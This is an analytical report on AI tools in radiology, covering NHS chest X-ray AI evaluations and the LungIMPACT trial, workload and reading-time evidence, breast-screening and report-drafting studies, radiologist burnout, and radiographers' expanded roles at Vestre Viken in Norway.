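Because of the delays, the first phase of the evaluation could provide little evidence about daily use. *Mixed-methods Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Diagnostics (Phase 2)* (Ramsay, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2025) describes plans for a second phase, with detailed studies of three trusts and briefer ones of up to nine more. The researchers aimed to interview up to 32 staff and 18 patients or carers at the three main trusts, and to combine the interviews with data on scans, waiting times and costs.

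Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (16 March 2026), an interview with three members of the evaluation team, gives the final results. Where the team could measure it, the AI prioritised about 90% of the images that were highly suspicious for cancer. Suspected cancers were also more likely than less urgent images to have a result within 24 hours. But departments may well have been reading urgent images sooner even before they had AI, so this comparison doesn't show how much time the software saved.

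Results at later stages of care were inconsistent. Some trusts followed up more patients after introducing AI and others followed up fewer. The evaluators could not say why, but suggested existing backlogs, differences in staffing and local precautions against AI errors as possible reasons. Outcomes were better at trusts without serious problems in CT capacity, which makes sense, since a faster X-ray report helps a patient little if no CT appointment is available. The evaluators judged the tools cost-effective, although the gain in patients' health was negligible.

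Many trusts could not easily tell whether AI was helping them. NHS England had made funding conditional on trusts supplying figures from before the launch, but seven of the ten networks in the first phase had trouble producing them quickly. Staff often had to combine records from several systems by hand. Chris Sherlaw-Johnson, one of the evaluators, was most surprised that trusts were so poorly equipped to monitor the effects and that this had apparently played no part in deciding which sites got funding.

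Angus Ramsay, who led the evaluation, was most surprised by how much staff liked the tools. They valued help with prioritising and making decisions, and found it reassuring to have a second check. This response was more positive than might have been expected from the first phase, when some senior clinicians worried about AI making decisions without them and about who would be accountable for a missed condition, and the training didn't address those worries.

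The tools may have been well received partly because they left staff in charge. Readers were trained to finish their own assessment before looking at the AI result, and to give their own view precedence. This protects against automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine even when it is wrong. It also means the software does none of the reading for them, so any gain in speed has to come from the order of the queue. The evaluators found that staff and patients would want much stronger monitoring if AI ever worked autonomously.

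### A lung cancer tool at five hospitals

Interviews at five English radiology departments give a similar picture of staff opinion. For *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*, Stavropoulou, Scarbrough and colleagues (2026) visited the departments between September 2022 and January 2024, as they introduced their first AI tool, which checks chest X-rays for signs of lung cancer. The researchers carried out 34 interviews with radiologists, radiographers and other staff, 11 before the launch and 23 after, and also spoke to patients, carers and people from the AI company.

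Staff valued the tool as support for repetitive work but were very sceptical about letting it write the main report. They complained that it flagged too many harmless findings and could not assess an image critically. Opinions of its triage function depended on how busy the department was. Staff and the company both struggled with fragmented regulation and were unsure who in the NHS was responsible for approving what. The invitations went to people involved in introducing the tool, so colleagues who had ignored it were probably underrepresented in the study.

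The interviews were part of a randomised trial, evidently LungIMPACT, which tested the triage function directly. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) analysed 93,326 chest X-rays requested by GPs and other primary care staff. On randomly chosen days, the software moved suspicious X-rays to the front of the queue, while on the other days the queue ran as usual. Readers could see the AI's findings every day, so the trial measured only the effect of changing the order.

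The median wait for a chest X-ray report fell from 47 to 34 hours with AI prioritisation, according to NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays does not speed up lung cancer*. But the median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with prioritisation and 46 days without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After adjustment for the skewed waiting times, the estimated time to diagnosis was 2% shorter with prioritisation, with a plausible range from 17% shorter to 16% longer. The median time to a CT scan was 53 days in both groups.

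Nick Woznitza, the trial's principal investigator, blamed the steps that follow the report, such as telling the patient and booking a CT scan and a clinic appointment. Only 172 patients had a CT scan on the day of their X-ray. Woznitza and colleagues concluded that hospitals should not use AI to reorder the queue for chest X-rays from primary care. Eight of the ten networks in the AI Diagnostic Fund study had chosen prioritisation as a function, although some also used their tools for emergency patients or inpatients, whom the trial did not include.

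The trial does not rule out a benefit from chest X-ray AI. In 53 patients who turned out to have cancer, the AI had marked the X-ray as abnormal but the radiology report had not. These patients waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days when both the AI and the reader had found an abnormality. Some of the 53 might have been diagnosed earlier if somebody had acted on the AI result. However, the result had been available to the readers of these X-rays, so showing it to them was not enough.

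### The 2026 roll-out

The UK government announced on 11 June 2026 that it would spend £20 million to bring chest X-ray AI to every NHS trust in England by 2029. It called the technology "proven" but did not mention LungIMPACT or the evaluation of its own Fund, both of which had appeared in March. Officials may have read them, since the evaluation covered NHS England's programme and the researchers shared findings as they went along. Nothing in the announcement suggests that the findings changed the plan.

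The figures in the announcement are also weaker than they look. The announcement says AI has given more than four million patients a faster lung cancer diagnosis or all-clear, but Digital Health's *Govt pledges £20m to roll out AI X-ray tools across NHS* (2026) says only that the technology supported the assessment of that many patients. A patient whose X-ray is analysed by AI does not necessarily get an answer sooner, and in LungIMPACT most of the pathway was no faster.

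The other main figure, from "early data", is that radiologists using AI now take an average of four days to analyse scans, compared with eight days "for the most complex cases previously". If the four-day average covers all scans, it is being compared with only the most complex earlier cases, and would show an improvement even if nothing had changed. The government did not publish the data or say which trusts it came from.

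It also expects the tools to help more patients start treatment within 62 days of a GP referral. LungIMPACT found no significant difference in time to treatment, although it tested only prioritisation and a full deployment may include other changes. The researchers' findings are much closer to the view of Cancer Research UK's chief executive, who supported the investment in the announcement but said AI could speed up diagnosis only with enough staff, capacity and well-designed pathways.

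### Is it better to adopt early or wait?

One argument for adopting early is that the shortage will get worse. Sherlaw-Johnson said in the Nuffield Trust interview that a trust that is coping today may need AI when pressure increases. Because installation is slow, a trust that waits for a crisis would get its software well after the crisis began. Early projects can also have lasting benefits. One network in the Fund used the programme to move its trusts onto a common PACS, which delayed the AI but should make future tools easier to install.

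This argument depends on how well the tool can relieve the shortage. A tool that reorders a queue doesn't add reading capacity, and one that readers consult after finishing their own assessment adds a step. Introducing a tool also takes clinicians and IT staff away from other work immediately, while the benefit is uncertain. The shortage is a good reason to look for software that saves radiologists' time, but not to buy it before it has been shown to do so.

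The second argument is that hospitals can learn whether AI helps only by using it. This is largely true. Only six of the 114 studies of AI in radiology that Ramsay and colleagues reviewed had evaluated how hospitals put it into practice. Laboratory tests of accuracy could not have predicted that faster X-ray reports would make so little difference to patients waiting for a CT scan, so someone had to install the software to find out.

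Using AI produces evidence only if somebody measures the results, and many trusts in the Fund could not do this properly. LungIMPACT produced a clear result with five trusts because it switched AI prioritisation on and off at random and tracked what happened to patients. The Fund covered 66 trusts, but its evaluators could not explain why follow-up rose in some places and fell in others.

Ramsay advises starting with the problem rather than the solution. For chest X-rays, this would mean finding out where patients wait. A trust with slow reporting and available CT appointments has a reasonable case for trying prioritisation. A trust that already reports quickly has little to gain, and one with a long CT queue would probably do better to spend the money on CT. Under this advice, hospitals need not wait for perfect evidence, but trusts should not all be given the same tool as if they had the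 same problem.

The 2026 roll-out could still produce much better evidence than the first round. Trusts will start at different times over about three years, so the NHS could choose the order at random and compare trusts that have AI with trusts still waiting. The June announcement does not include a plan to do this.

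## Does AI reduce radiologists' workload?

The case for buying AI during a staff shortage depends on whether it saves radiologists' time. There is little good evidence that tools that mark abnormalities save time in everyday hospital work, and some radiologists say the tools slow them down. The clearest saving comes from breast screening in Sweden, where AI allowed radiologists to read most mammograms once instead of twice. Software that drafts reports also seems to save time, but less in live use than in small tests.

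Studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Reading time is how long a radiologist spends on a scan, while turnaround time also includes the wait before anyone opens it. In LungIMPACT, the median wait for a chest X-ray report fell by 13 hours, but someone still had to read every X-ray.

### Why an accurate tool can add work

A radiologist with a detection tool usually still reads the whole scan. They also check each of the software's flags against the images and dismiss the false ones. Curtis Langlotz, who directs a Stanford University centre for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection and triage tools can slow radiology down because of this extra work.

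Late AI results add to radiologists' work. In the survey reported in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, radiologists who read brain scans remotely complained of late output, second-guessing and extra messages to colleagues. Parikh and Lexa (2026) write in *Radiologist burnout* that some radiologists also add a statement to the report explaining why they disagree with the AI.

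AI can take up radiologists' time even when it finds nothing. *Human-AI Interaction With AI-Assisted Tumor Overlays in Pediatric Whole-Body Magnetic Resonance Imaging* describes a test of software that highlights possible tumours in children. The radiologists seemed to double-check both the areas the AI had marked and those it hadn't, which made them slower.

An invented example shows how the time spent checking AI output adds up. Suppose a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity analyses 1,000 CT scans, 50 of which show the disease. It correctly flags 45 of those 50 and wrongly flags 95 of the other 950. Suppose a radiologist needs 10 seconds to view each output and another minute to dismiss each false flag.

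| Extra work | Calculation | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing the outputs | 1,000 × 10 seconds | 2 hours 47 minutes |
| Dismissing false flags | 95 × 1 minute | 1 hour 35 minutes |
| Total | | 4 hours 22 minutes |

This comes to about 16 seconds a scan, so the tool must save at least that much time elsewhere to avoid adding to the radiologist's workload, perhaps by measuring a nodule or filling in part of the report. The example understates the added time because it includes none for the 45 true flags, some of which will be findings that the radiologist would otherwise have missed and now has to describe.

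Radiologists spend most of the added time viewing outputs rather than dealing with false flags. If the software showed an output only when it found something, the radiologist would open only 140 outputs and the break-even point would fall to about 7 seconds. Halving false flags while still showing every output would only reduce it to about 13 seconds. But with outputs shown only for findings, a radiologist who sees none can't tell whether the scan was clear or the software failed.

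The result also depends heavily on how long it takes to dismiss a false flag. If the radiologist has to compare the scan with older ones or ask a colleague, and this takes five minutes instead of one, the tool must save more than 38 seconds a scan to reduce the radiologist's workload.

### A chest CT tool in Brisbane

Radiologists at the Brisbane hospital where Naicker and colleagues worked had hoped that AI would ease their workload. The hospital's chest CT tool highlights possible abnormalities in several organs. Four radiologists had tried it in 2021 and liked it. The researchers then held 43 interviews before, during and after its introduction to the whole department, 20 with registrars (doctors training as radiologists), 16 with consultants and seven with radiographers.

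| | Before | During the rollout | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 16 | 9 | 18 |
| Barriers | 56 | 55 | 82 |
| Enablers | 18 | 14 | 33 |
| Barriers per interview | 3.5 | 6.1 | 4.6 |

The number of barriers per interview peaked during the rollout and then eased, though not to its starting level. The total rose from 55 to 82, but the researchers did twice as many interviews after the rollout as during it, so the rise doesn't show that the tool became more troublesome with use. The per-interview comparison is rough, because a long interview can produce more barriers than a short one.

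The kind of barrier also changed. Before the tool arrived, nearly half of the barriers were organisational, such as poor planning and a lack of training. During the rollout, 31 of the 55 barriers were about the technology, as were 41 of the 82 afterwards.

One consultant had hoped AI would help registrars finish more reports, but another, who had used similar software, warned that "you could spend all day circling these things". During the rollout, the tool added extra sets of images to the end of each scan, and colleagues asked a consultant what they were for. One registrar remembered a single meeting about the tool but no training. Another registrar called its accuracy "a splatter approach". A consultant wanted a simple traffic-light display instead of so much data.

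Some of these problems continued after the rollout. The order of the AI images differed from scanner to scanner, and sometimes the images were missing. One consultant complained that the software had circled faeces in the bowel. Another, who usually ignored the software, said it slowed radiologists down because they had to verify "each little dot". A third said radiologists believe they have to comment on anything that appears on the screen in case of a legal claim, so ignoring the software may not feel safe.

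Other radiologists used the tool as a second check. One consultant looked for lung nodules first and then compared the result with the software's. Another used it as a checklist for complicated scans with many findings. A third usually wrote the report before looking at the AI result and seldom changed it afterwards. Because this check is added to a complete reading, it can't save much time. During the rollout, a registrar also found the tool useful for choosing which cases to read first when there was a backlog.

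Naicker and colleagues did not time anyone's work, so their study shows how the tool added work but not how much. Technical problems kept use low during the rollout. Only nine people were interviewed more than once, so some of the change in views over time may come from interviewing different people. The researchers recommend first running a tool in "shadow mode", in which it analyses real scans but clinicians don't act on the results. This would probably have revealed the surplus images before they reached every radiologist's screen.

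*Radiologists’ Perspectives on AI Integration in Mammographic Breast Cancer Screening* surveyed 17 radiologists in Singapore, each of whom had read at least 500 mammograms with AI. Only seven agreed that AI reduced their workload. The other ten thought it increased their workload because they spent longer on cases where they disagreed with the software. One radiologist interviewed for the study felt obliged to investigate when the AI flagged a mammogram that had looked normal.

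### Several tools at once

Buying several tools can multiply these problems. Imaging Technology News' *Taming AI Sprawl in Radiology* (2026) describes a radiologist reading one chest CT with three of them. One tool writes its findings into PACS, another puts a risk score in its own worklist, and the third needs a separate login. The tools use different definitions of "urgent", and their results arrive at different times.

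The article's main source is Lior Eshel, whose company sells a platform for combining AI outputs, so he has a reason to stress the problem. But he claims that a second tool brings a smaller gain than the first and adds another stream of alerts, which is plausible because the Brisbane radiologists struggled with too much output from a single product.

Running more tools also produces more false flags. Suppose a hospital runs three tools on every chest CT, each for a different condition and each with 90% specificity. If their errors are independent, a scan with none of the conditions has a 27% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.9³). With five tools, the chance is 41%. If each of the three tools took as much time as the tool in the earlier example, together they would have to save about 47 seconds a scan to offset that time.

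A shared platform could remove the extra logins and show all the results in one place, which would reduce viewing time, but it would not make the findings more accurate. If it hid doubtful flags to reduce clutter, it would also hide some real disease. Each triage tool sorts only its own cases, so a department with more than one must also decide whether, for example, a suspected brain haemorrhage goes ahead of a suspected lung clot.

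### What 117,063 lung scans show about speed

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) is a much larger study of radiologists working with a detection tool. It covers 117,063 CT scans for suspected pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs), which 389 radiologists at an eight-site American health system read between 2012 and 2024. The sites introduced the tool between 2019 and 2022. When it detected a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the queue and displayed an orange alert.

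In the first year, radiologists rejected nearly 30% of the clots the AI reported. By the second year, they rejected about 12%, and the rate then roughly levelled off. When the AI found no clot, radiologists diagnosed one in only about 3% of scans. Some radiologists still rejected half of the clots the AI reported, while others accepted nearly all of them.

Fewer disagreements probably mean less work. They may have fallen because radiologists learned that the tool was usually right, or because they started to defer to it too readily, and the data don't show which. False alarms were much less of a burden than in the invented example above. The AI flagged a clot that the radiologist did not diagnose in 1.7% of scans, or 17 in every 1,000.

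The results on speed are much less clear than the paper's abstract suggests. Average time from order to diagnosis was 3.57 hours before the AI and 3.72 hours with it. This includes the waits for the scan and for a radiologist, although Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues sometimes call it reading time. The median time to finish a report was about nine minutes, so radiologists could have become several minutes faster or slower without much effect on the average time from order to diagnosis.

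The researchers also stress that the average radiologist went from reading 5.3 of these scans a month to 10.4, while patients' death rates stayed about the same. They suggest that AI may have made the work more efficient, but acknowledge that changes in staffing or growing demand could explain the increase. The hospitals did about 300 of these scans a month in 2013 and 1,200 to 1,600 by 2021 and 2022, so radiologists would probably have had more to read with or without AI. Even ten scans a month is a small part of a radiologist's job, and the study doesn't show what happened to the rest of it.

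Faster triage is unlikely to explain any gain. The typical radiologist had already opened the scan when 99.7% of alerts arrived, so the tool was mostly a second opinion during the reading. Radiologists finished their reports on flagged scans an average of 26 minutes sooner when they moved the cursor over the AI's image than when they did not. The median difference was only 1.4 minutes, which suggests a few very slow cases account for most of the average difference. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to use the different dates on which the sites introduced the AI to estimate its causal effect in later work.

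AI triage for lung clots can work better when the alert arrives in time. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (2025) compared report turnaround times before and after a hospital introduced it. For scans that showed a clot, the average time during working hours fell from 69 to 47 minutes. It did not change significantly outside working hours, when reports were already quicker. Faster reports shorten patients' waits, but radiologists still have the same number of scans to read.

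### Breast screening, where AI removes a reading

Breast screening programmes in many European countries have two radiologists read every mammogram. AI can replace one of these readings, whereas for most hospital scans it would be an additional check.

In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers tested this by randomly assigning 105,934 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI. In the AI group, the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The radiologists could see what the AI had marked.

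Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the screen-reading workload fell by 44%. The reduction comes from reading most mammograms once instead of twice. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% went to a single reader, so every 100 mammograms needed about 110 readings instead of 200, a reduction of 45%. The published figure evidently counts readings rather than hours. A single reader who knows that nobody else will look may take longer, so the saving in hours could be smaller, but readings would have to take much longer to cancel it out.

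The trial also tested whether fewer readings led to more missed cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening round. The trial aimed to show that the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher, and the data ruled out an increase of more than 18%. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

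AI also added little follow-up work. In an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women, radiologists recalled 2.2% for further tests with AI and 2.0% without it, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*. That is about two extra recalls per 1,000 women, compared with several hundred fewer readings.

*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports a similar result from routine screening in Denmark, where reading workload fell by 33.5% after AI was introduced. Recalls fell by about a fifth, and radiologists found more cancers. This is weaker evidence than MASAI because it does not come from a randomised trial, but it suggests that the saving can also be achieved outside a trial. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* notes that the gains depend on which tool a programme uses and how it fits into the screening process.

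This saving is hard to copy in the rest of a hospital. One radiologist normally interprets a chest CT, so removing that reading would leave none, which UK law does not allow. Countries where a single radiologist reads each mammogram, such as the United States, have no second reading to remove. Vestre Viken, the Norwegian trust that uses AI to help decide who can go home, still has radiologists read every fracture X-ray the next day. The MASAI result is therefore strong evidence for AI in double-read breast screening, but it gives little indication of whether tools that mark fractures or lung nodules will save radiologists time.

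### Reports that AI drafts

Report-drafting software also replaces a task radiologists already do, which is dictating the report or filling in a template. It can save them time if correcting the draft is quicker than writing the report from scratch.

The best evidence from routine work comes from Northwestern University's 12-hospital health system near Chicago. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) compared 11,980 X-ray readings that used an AI-drafted report with 11,980 earlier readings by the same radiologists. The average time per X-ray study fell by 15.5%, from 189 to 160 seconds. Radiologists who did not use the drafts showed no clear change over the same period, so a general improvement in the department is a less likely explanation.

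Other radiologists reviewed 800 of the reports without knowing which had started as AI drafts and found no difference in accuracy. Radiologists later had to correct or add to 17 of the AI-assisted reports and 16 of the earlier ones. However, the study was not randomised, and at most about two dozen radiologists used the drafts, so people who liked the software may have been overrepresented. The estimate of time saved was also imprecise, with a likely range of about 8 to 51 seconds per study.

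The drafts needed a lot of editing. The changes amounted to about 31% of the draft's word count for a typical chest X-ray and 63% for other X-rays. The radiologists still saved time, perhaps because changing a sentence is faster than deciding how to begin one.

Tests outside routine work have found bigger savings. Radiologists in a reader assessment for *NV-Reason-CT* (2026) reported spending an average of 26 minutes per CT scan without AI and 13 minutes with it. In *AI-Assisted Brain Tumor MRI Reporting and Treatment-Planning Segmentation*, an experienced neuroradiologist completed reports on 30 brain scans in 28 minutes with AI and 43 minutes without it. These figures probably overstate what a busy department would gain. Junior radiologists at two Beijing hospitals typically took about seven minutes to draft a chest CT report, so AI may save less time on an ordinary shift than in a test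 where each scan takes 26 minutes.

A radiologist also has to check that the draft is right. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* cites a large chest X-ray study in which reviewers accepted 70.5% of AI reports and 73.3% of radiologists' reports. They judged that 18.5% of the AI reports and 17.8% of the radiologists' reports had missed something. The AI reports were close to the radiologists' in quality, but a radiologist who signed them without looking carefully would still let through many errors. How much time AI saves therefore depends largely on how carefully radiologists check the drafts, and a very large saving might mean they are not checking carefully enough.

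The Beijing hospitals show that the same kind of software can have different effects at different hospitals. *Measuring the Impact of AI on Report-Drafting Efficiency* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 185,044 CT reports from before and after the hospitals introduced software that finds and measures lung nodules and writes the corresponding findings. To allow for other changes, the study compared chest CT with other CT scans, which the software didn't help with. By the second year, drafting at one hospital was 2.66 minutes faster than expected. At the other, it was 0.9 minutes slower in the first year, although this could be chance, and the study had no second-year data for that hospital.

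Across both hospitals, the AI appeared to add 0.86 minutes per report. This average is not very useful because it combines hospitals at different stages and hides a substantial time saving at one of them. The results are consistent with radiologists needing a year or more to benefit, but they could also reflect differences between the departments. A hospital may therefore reject a tool that would eventually help if it decides after three months, or sign a long contract for later savings that never come.

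Reviews of the wider evidence have reached different conclusions. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis in which AI assistance reduced reading time by 27%. Parikh and Lexa describe another review of 48 studies, in which about two thirds of those that measured time reported a reduction, but pooling the comparable studies showed no significant effect. More than half of the 48 studies had declared or potential conflicts of interest. Results vary even within one type of scan. *Improving Early Prostate Cancer Detection Through Artificial Intelligence* lists studies in which reporting time fell from 170 to 66 seconds, barely changed, or rose from about 4 to 4.7 minutes. Because the tools differ so much, their average effect is a poor guide to the effect of any one tool.

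### Does AI make burnout better or worse?

Time savings matter partly because many radiologists are exhausted. *Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Burnout* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 6,726 radiologists at Chinese hospitals. After adjustment for differences between the groups, 40.9% of regular AI users met the study's definition of burnout, compared with 38.6% of other radiologists. The association between AI use and burnout was stronger among those who used AI most often and among those who viewed it less favourably.

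The survey cannot show that AI caused burnout. It measured AI use and burnout at the same time, so exhausted radiologists may have turned to AI for help. AI users also had heavier workloads, with a median of 131 images a day compared with 100 for the others, and were much more likely to work in large hospitals. The researchers adjusted for these differences but had no data on other possible causes, such as how well department managers treated staff. Respondents also reported their own AI use, and the most burned-out radiologists may not have replied.

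Even if the association is causal, the gap of 2.3 percentage points is small. The survey also describes the tools of 2023, before most hospitals had software that could draft a report, so it is better evidence about detection tools than about newer products.

Parikh and Lexa describe another, later Chinese study, by Fang and colleagues, in which radiologists who had used AI for longer had less burnout. This could mean that AI becomes helpful with experience, or that radiologists who found it exhausting stopped using it or left. Parikh and Lexa consider the evidence too limited and contradictory to draw a conclusion either way.

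They also point out that reading fewer scans may not make radiologists' work easier. If AI took over the normal scans, radiologists would spend all their time on difficult ones, such as brain tumours after surgery. Departments might also give each radiologist more scans to read if AI made reading faster. A study could test these possibilities by following the same radiologists from before their hospital introduced AI until well afterwards, but both Chinese studies surveyed people only once.

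## What work moves to radiographers, and on what terms?

In these studies, radiographers using AI tools take on decisions more than reporting. At Vestre Viken, a Norwegian trust, radiographers use the fracture tool BoneView to help decide who can go home. Patients wait less and emergency doctors see fewer people, but radiologists have saved little or no time. Many radiographers welcomed the wider role. However, the trust did not consult them beforehand, and some complained that the new responsibility came without extra training or pay.

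### Reporting radiographers before AI

Radiographers took on some of radiologists' work long before AI. *Ripple Effects of Reporting Radiographers in Diagnostic Imaging Departments in Norway* (Lundanes, Sivertsen and colleagues, 2023) traces the change to the British "red dot" system of the 1980s. Radiographers marked X-rays that showed an obvious abnormality so that a radiologist would report them sooner. Formal courses in reporting followed in the 1990s, and British universities now teach it at master's level. In 2015–16, reporting radiographers and sonographers, who carry out ultrasound scans, wrote 21% of all imaging reports in England.

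In the UK, radiographers who do this work hold a qualification and have a recognised status. The College of Radiographers' career framework treats reporting as enhanced or advanced practice, according to *From education to practice*. Reporting radiographers in the NHS are usually on a higher pay band than colleagues who only take images.

Reporting radiographers seem to do good work. Lundanes and colleagues cite a study in which they missed fewer fractures than doctors training in radiology, with a 5% difference in sensitivity. A Danish study, *AI in diagnostic radiology* (2026), used reporting radiographers' reports as the correct answers when it compared two versions of a fracture tool.

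Norway has only 20 to 30 reporting radiographers, all of whom work on bone X-rays. A Norwegian course opened in 2016 but trained only one class, and several radiologists publicly opposed both the training and the posts. Departments that have reporting radiographers seem to value them. For *Reporting radiographers in Norway*, Berntsen, Myklebust and Kjelle (2023) interviewed 11 reporting radiographers, radiologists and managers, who considered the training demanding and the radiographers' competence adequate. The radiographers interviewed by Lundanes and colleagues found reporting radiographers easier to approach with questions than busy radiologists. Both studies are small, and people who work closely with a reporting radiographer may be unusually supportive.

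Reporting also takes radiographers away from the scanner, so somebody else has to cover their usual work. The Society of Radiographers' *Radiographer reporting grows as NHS struggles with radiology staff shortages* makes this point and gives an average UK vacancy rate of 10.5% for diagnostic radiographers in 2020. Moving reporting from radiologists to radiographers therefore adds work to a profession that is also short of staff.

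### Vestre Viken's old and new workflows

The Vestre Viken hospital trust serves about 500,000 people in southern Norway. Its imaging volume was growing by 5% to 10% a year without a matching increase in staff, and it hoped that AI would free radiologists' time. It introduced the AI tool BoneView at four hospitals and a smaller infirmary between August and December 2023. Severinsen and colleagues followed the project from 2021 to 2024 through 65 interviews, a focus group and observation, including five hours watching radiographers use the tool.

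Each hospital previously had its own routine, but all of them sent patients back to the emergency department to wait, often for several hours, for a radiologist's assessment. The trust standardised the routines before the launch.

| | Before BoneView | With BoneView |
|---|---|---|
| No fracture found | Patient waits for a radiologist's assessment | Radiographer sends most patients home |
| Fracture found | Patient waits for a radiologist's assessment | Radiographer sends the patient to orthopaedics |
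| Doubtful result | Patient waits for a radiologist's assessment | Patient still waits for a radiologist's assessment |
| Radiologist's reading | While the patient waits | By the next day for every X-ray, sooner if the result is doubtful |

The trust began with fractures because mistakes there seldom do serious harm. If the software and the radiographer both miss a broken bone, the radiologist will probably find it the next day and the hospital can call the patient back. The tool was also nearly as accurate as the radiologists in the trust's own tests (91.3% versus 95.2%), according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI boosts clinical workflow in Norwegian hospital group* (2024).

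The next-day reading makes the new workflow safer, but it also explains why radiologists saved so little time. Antonopoulos wrote in the Radiological Society of North America's *Daily Bulletin* in 2024 that Line Tveiten, the radiographer who led the implementation, had expected shorter reading times but reported "no, or just small reductions". The evaluators also concluded in the Norwegian Centre for E-health Research's *Five Years That Transformed Patient Flow* that the project did not achieve this aim. Radiologists could, however, leave routine fractures until the next day and deal with complex cases first.

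A real saving would probably require radiologists to stop reading some of the images. Severinsen and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. Orthopaedic specialists could assess the positive X-rays with AI support, or radiographers could discharge patients with certain injuries without a radiologist checking afterwards. The second option would remove the check that made it reasonable to let radiographers make this decision without further training.

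### How much waiting did patients avoid?

Severinsen and colleagues report that in the first six months, radiographers sent 1,500 patients straight home, which saved about 55 days of waiting in total and 15 emergency consultations a day. The waiting time saved comes to an average of about 53 minutes for each patient sent home. This is worthwhile, but much less than the several hours that patients often waited before.

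The six-month period may be wrong. The Norwegian Centre for E-health Research's *Vestre Viken improves the patient pathway for approximately 39,000 patients annually* gave the same figures of 55 days and 15 consultations a day in December 2023, less than four months after the first launch. That rate would produce nearly 1,600 consultations over the shorter period, close to the 1,500 patients sent home, but more than 2,700 over six months, which is hard to reconcile with the patient count. If the shorter period is correct, the trust achieved these gains faster than the later paper suggests.

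By the end of 2024, Tveiten had data on more than 35,000 patients' X-rays. Radiographers had discharged more than 8,500 of these patients, which saved 250 days of waiting and about 6,000 consultations. That is an average of about 42 minutes of waiting per discharged patient, so the benefit seems to have lasted beyond the first few months. A more recent figure of 594 days comes from Philips (2026), which supplies the platform that BoneView runs on and has an interest in reporting a large total.

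Radiographers discharged about 24% of the patients. Severinsen and colleagues say that 50% to 60% of patients referred for imaging have a negative result, so radiographers may have sent home fewer than half of the patients without a fracture. Some of the others probably needed a doctor for another reason, such as a wound or a torn ligament. Emergency doctors can also ask to see a patient again whatever the AI result.

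All these savings are estimates. Tveiten told Antonopoulos that the trust measured the effects retrospectively because it had not introduced the tool as a study. The trust also had no comparison hospital. The main effect is still easy to believe, because a patient who goes home from the X-ray room no longer has to wait for a radiologist.

### What a few minutes' delay costs a radiographer

The software took about one to five minutes to return a result. Severinsen and colleagues point out that a radiographer may handle up to 60 X-rays in a shift, so a delay of two to five minutes for each would total two to five hours.

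That total greatly overstates the lost working time. Taking 60 X-rays in an eight-hour shift means one every eight minutes, so a radiographer can usually position the next patient while the software analyses the previous image. The delays also overlap when several patients are waiting. Radiographers don't always need the result, either. At another Norwegian hospital, in Vestfold, a radiographer who can see a fracture may send the patient on before the analysis has finished.

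The delay still creates some work. The radiographer has to return to each case, open the result, check it against the image and find the right patient in the waiting area. Even 30 seconds per case would add half an hour to a shift of 60 patients. On a quiet night shift, there may be no next patient to X-ray, so the radiographer has to wait for the result.

### What the radiographers thought of their new role

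The trust involved radiologists from the start. Some met the vendors, helped choose where to use AI and tested the software, although only a few had time to take part. Severinsen and colleagues report that the trust did not consult the radiographers before implementation, even though they became the main users. Tveiten, a member of the project team, is a radiographer, and the trust held workshops for the affected groups at each hospital before the launch. But a workshop on how to use a tool comes too late for staff to influence whether to buy it, and one radiographer cannot represent a whole department.

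Before the launch, radiographers were more optimistic than radiologists. Many liked having a larger part in assessing images and deciding where patients should go next. In the 2025 presentation *Implementering av kommersiell KI*, Severinsen listed gains for radiographers that included more interesting work, a stronger sense of ownership and less need to chase radiologists for an answer. Radiographers could also learn by comparing their view of an image with the software's.

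Other radiographers were concerned that they had to spend more time on each patient and that their responsibilities had changed without additional training or pay. Severinsen and colleagues found that the new role brought both empowerment and stress. They don't report how many radiographers held each view, so it is unclear whether the critics were a small minority.

Severinsen's presentation describes the tool as easy to use, with little training needed, yet the radiographers asked for more training. Both can be right, because learning to read a coloured label on a screen takes minutes, but recognising that the label is wrong requires some skill in interpreting X-rays. Reporting radiographers spend a long time acquiring that skill before they use it on patients.

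Severinsen and colleagues don't say how much extra time each patient took, but even a small amount could matter. Suppose each of the 35,000 patients took two more minutes of a radiographer's time, and each of the 6,000 avoided consultations would have taken a doctor ten minutes. Radiographers would have worked about 1,170 extra hours to save doctors 1,000 hours. Patients would still be far better off, since the 250 days of waiting saved amount to 6,000 hours. The change may well be worthwhile, but the trust would need enough radiographers to do the extra work.

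### How often do radiographers catch the software's mistakes?

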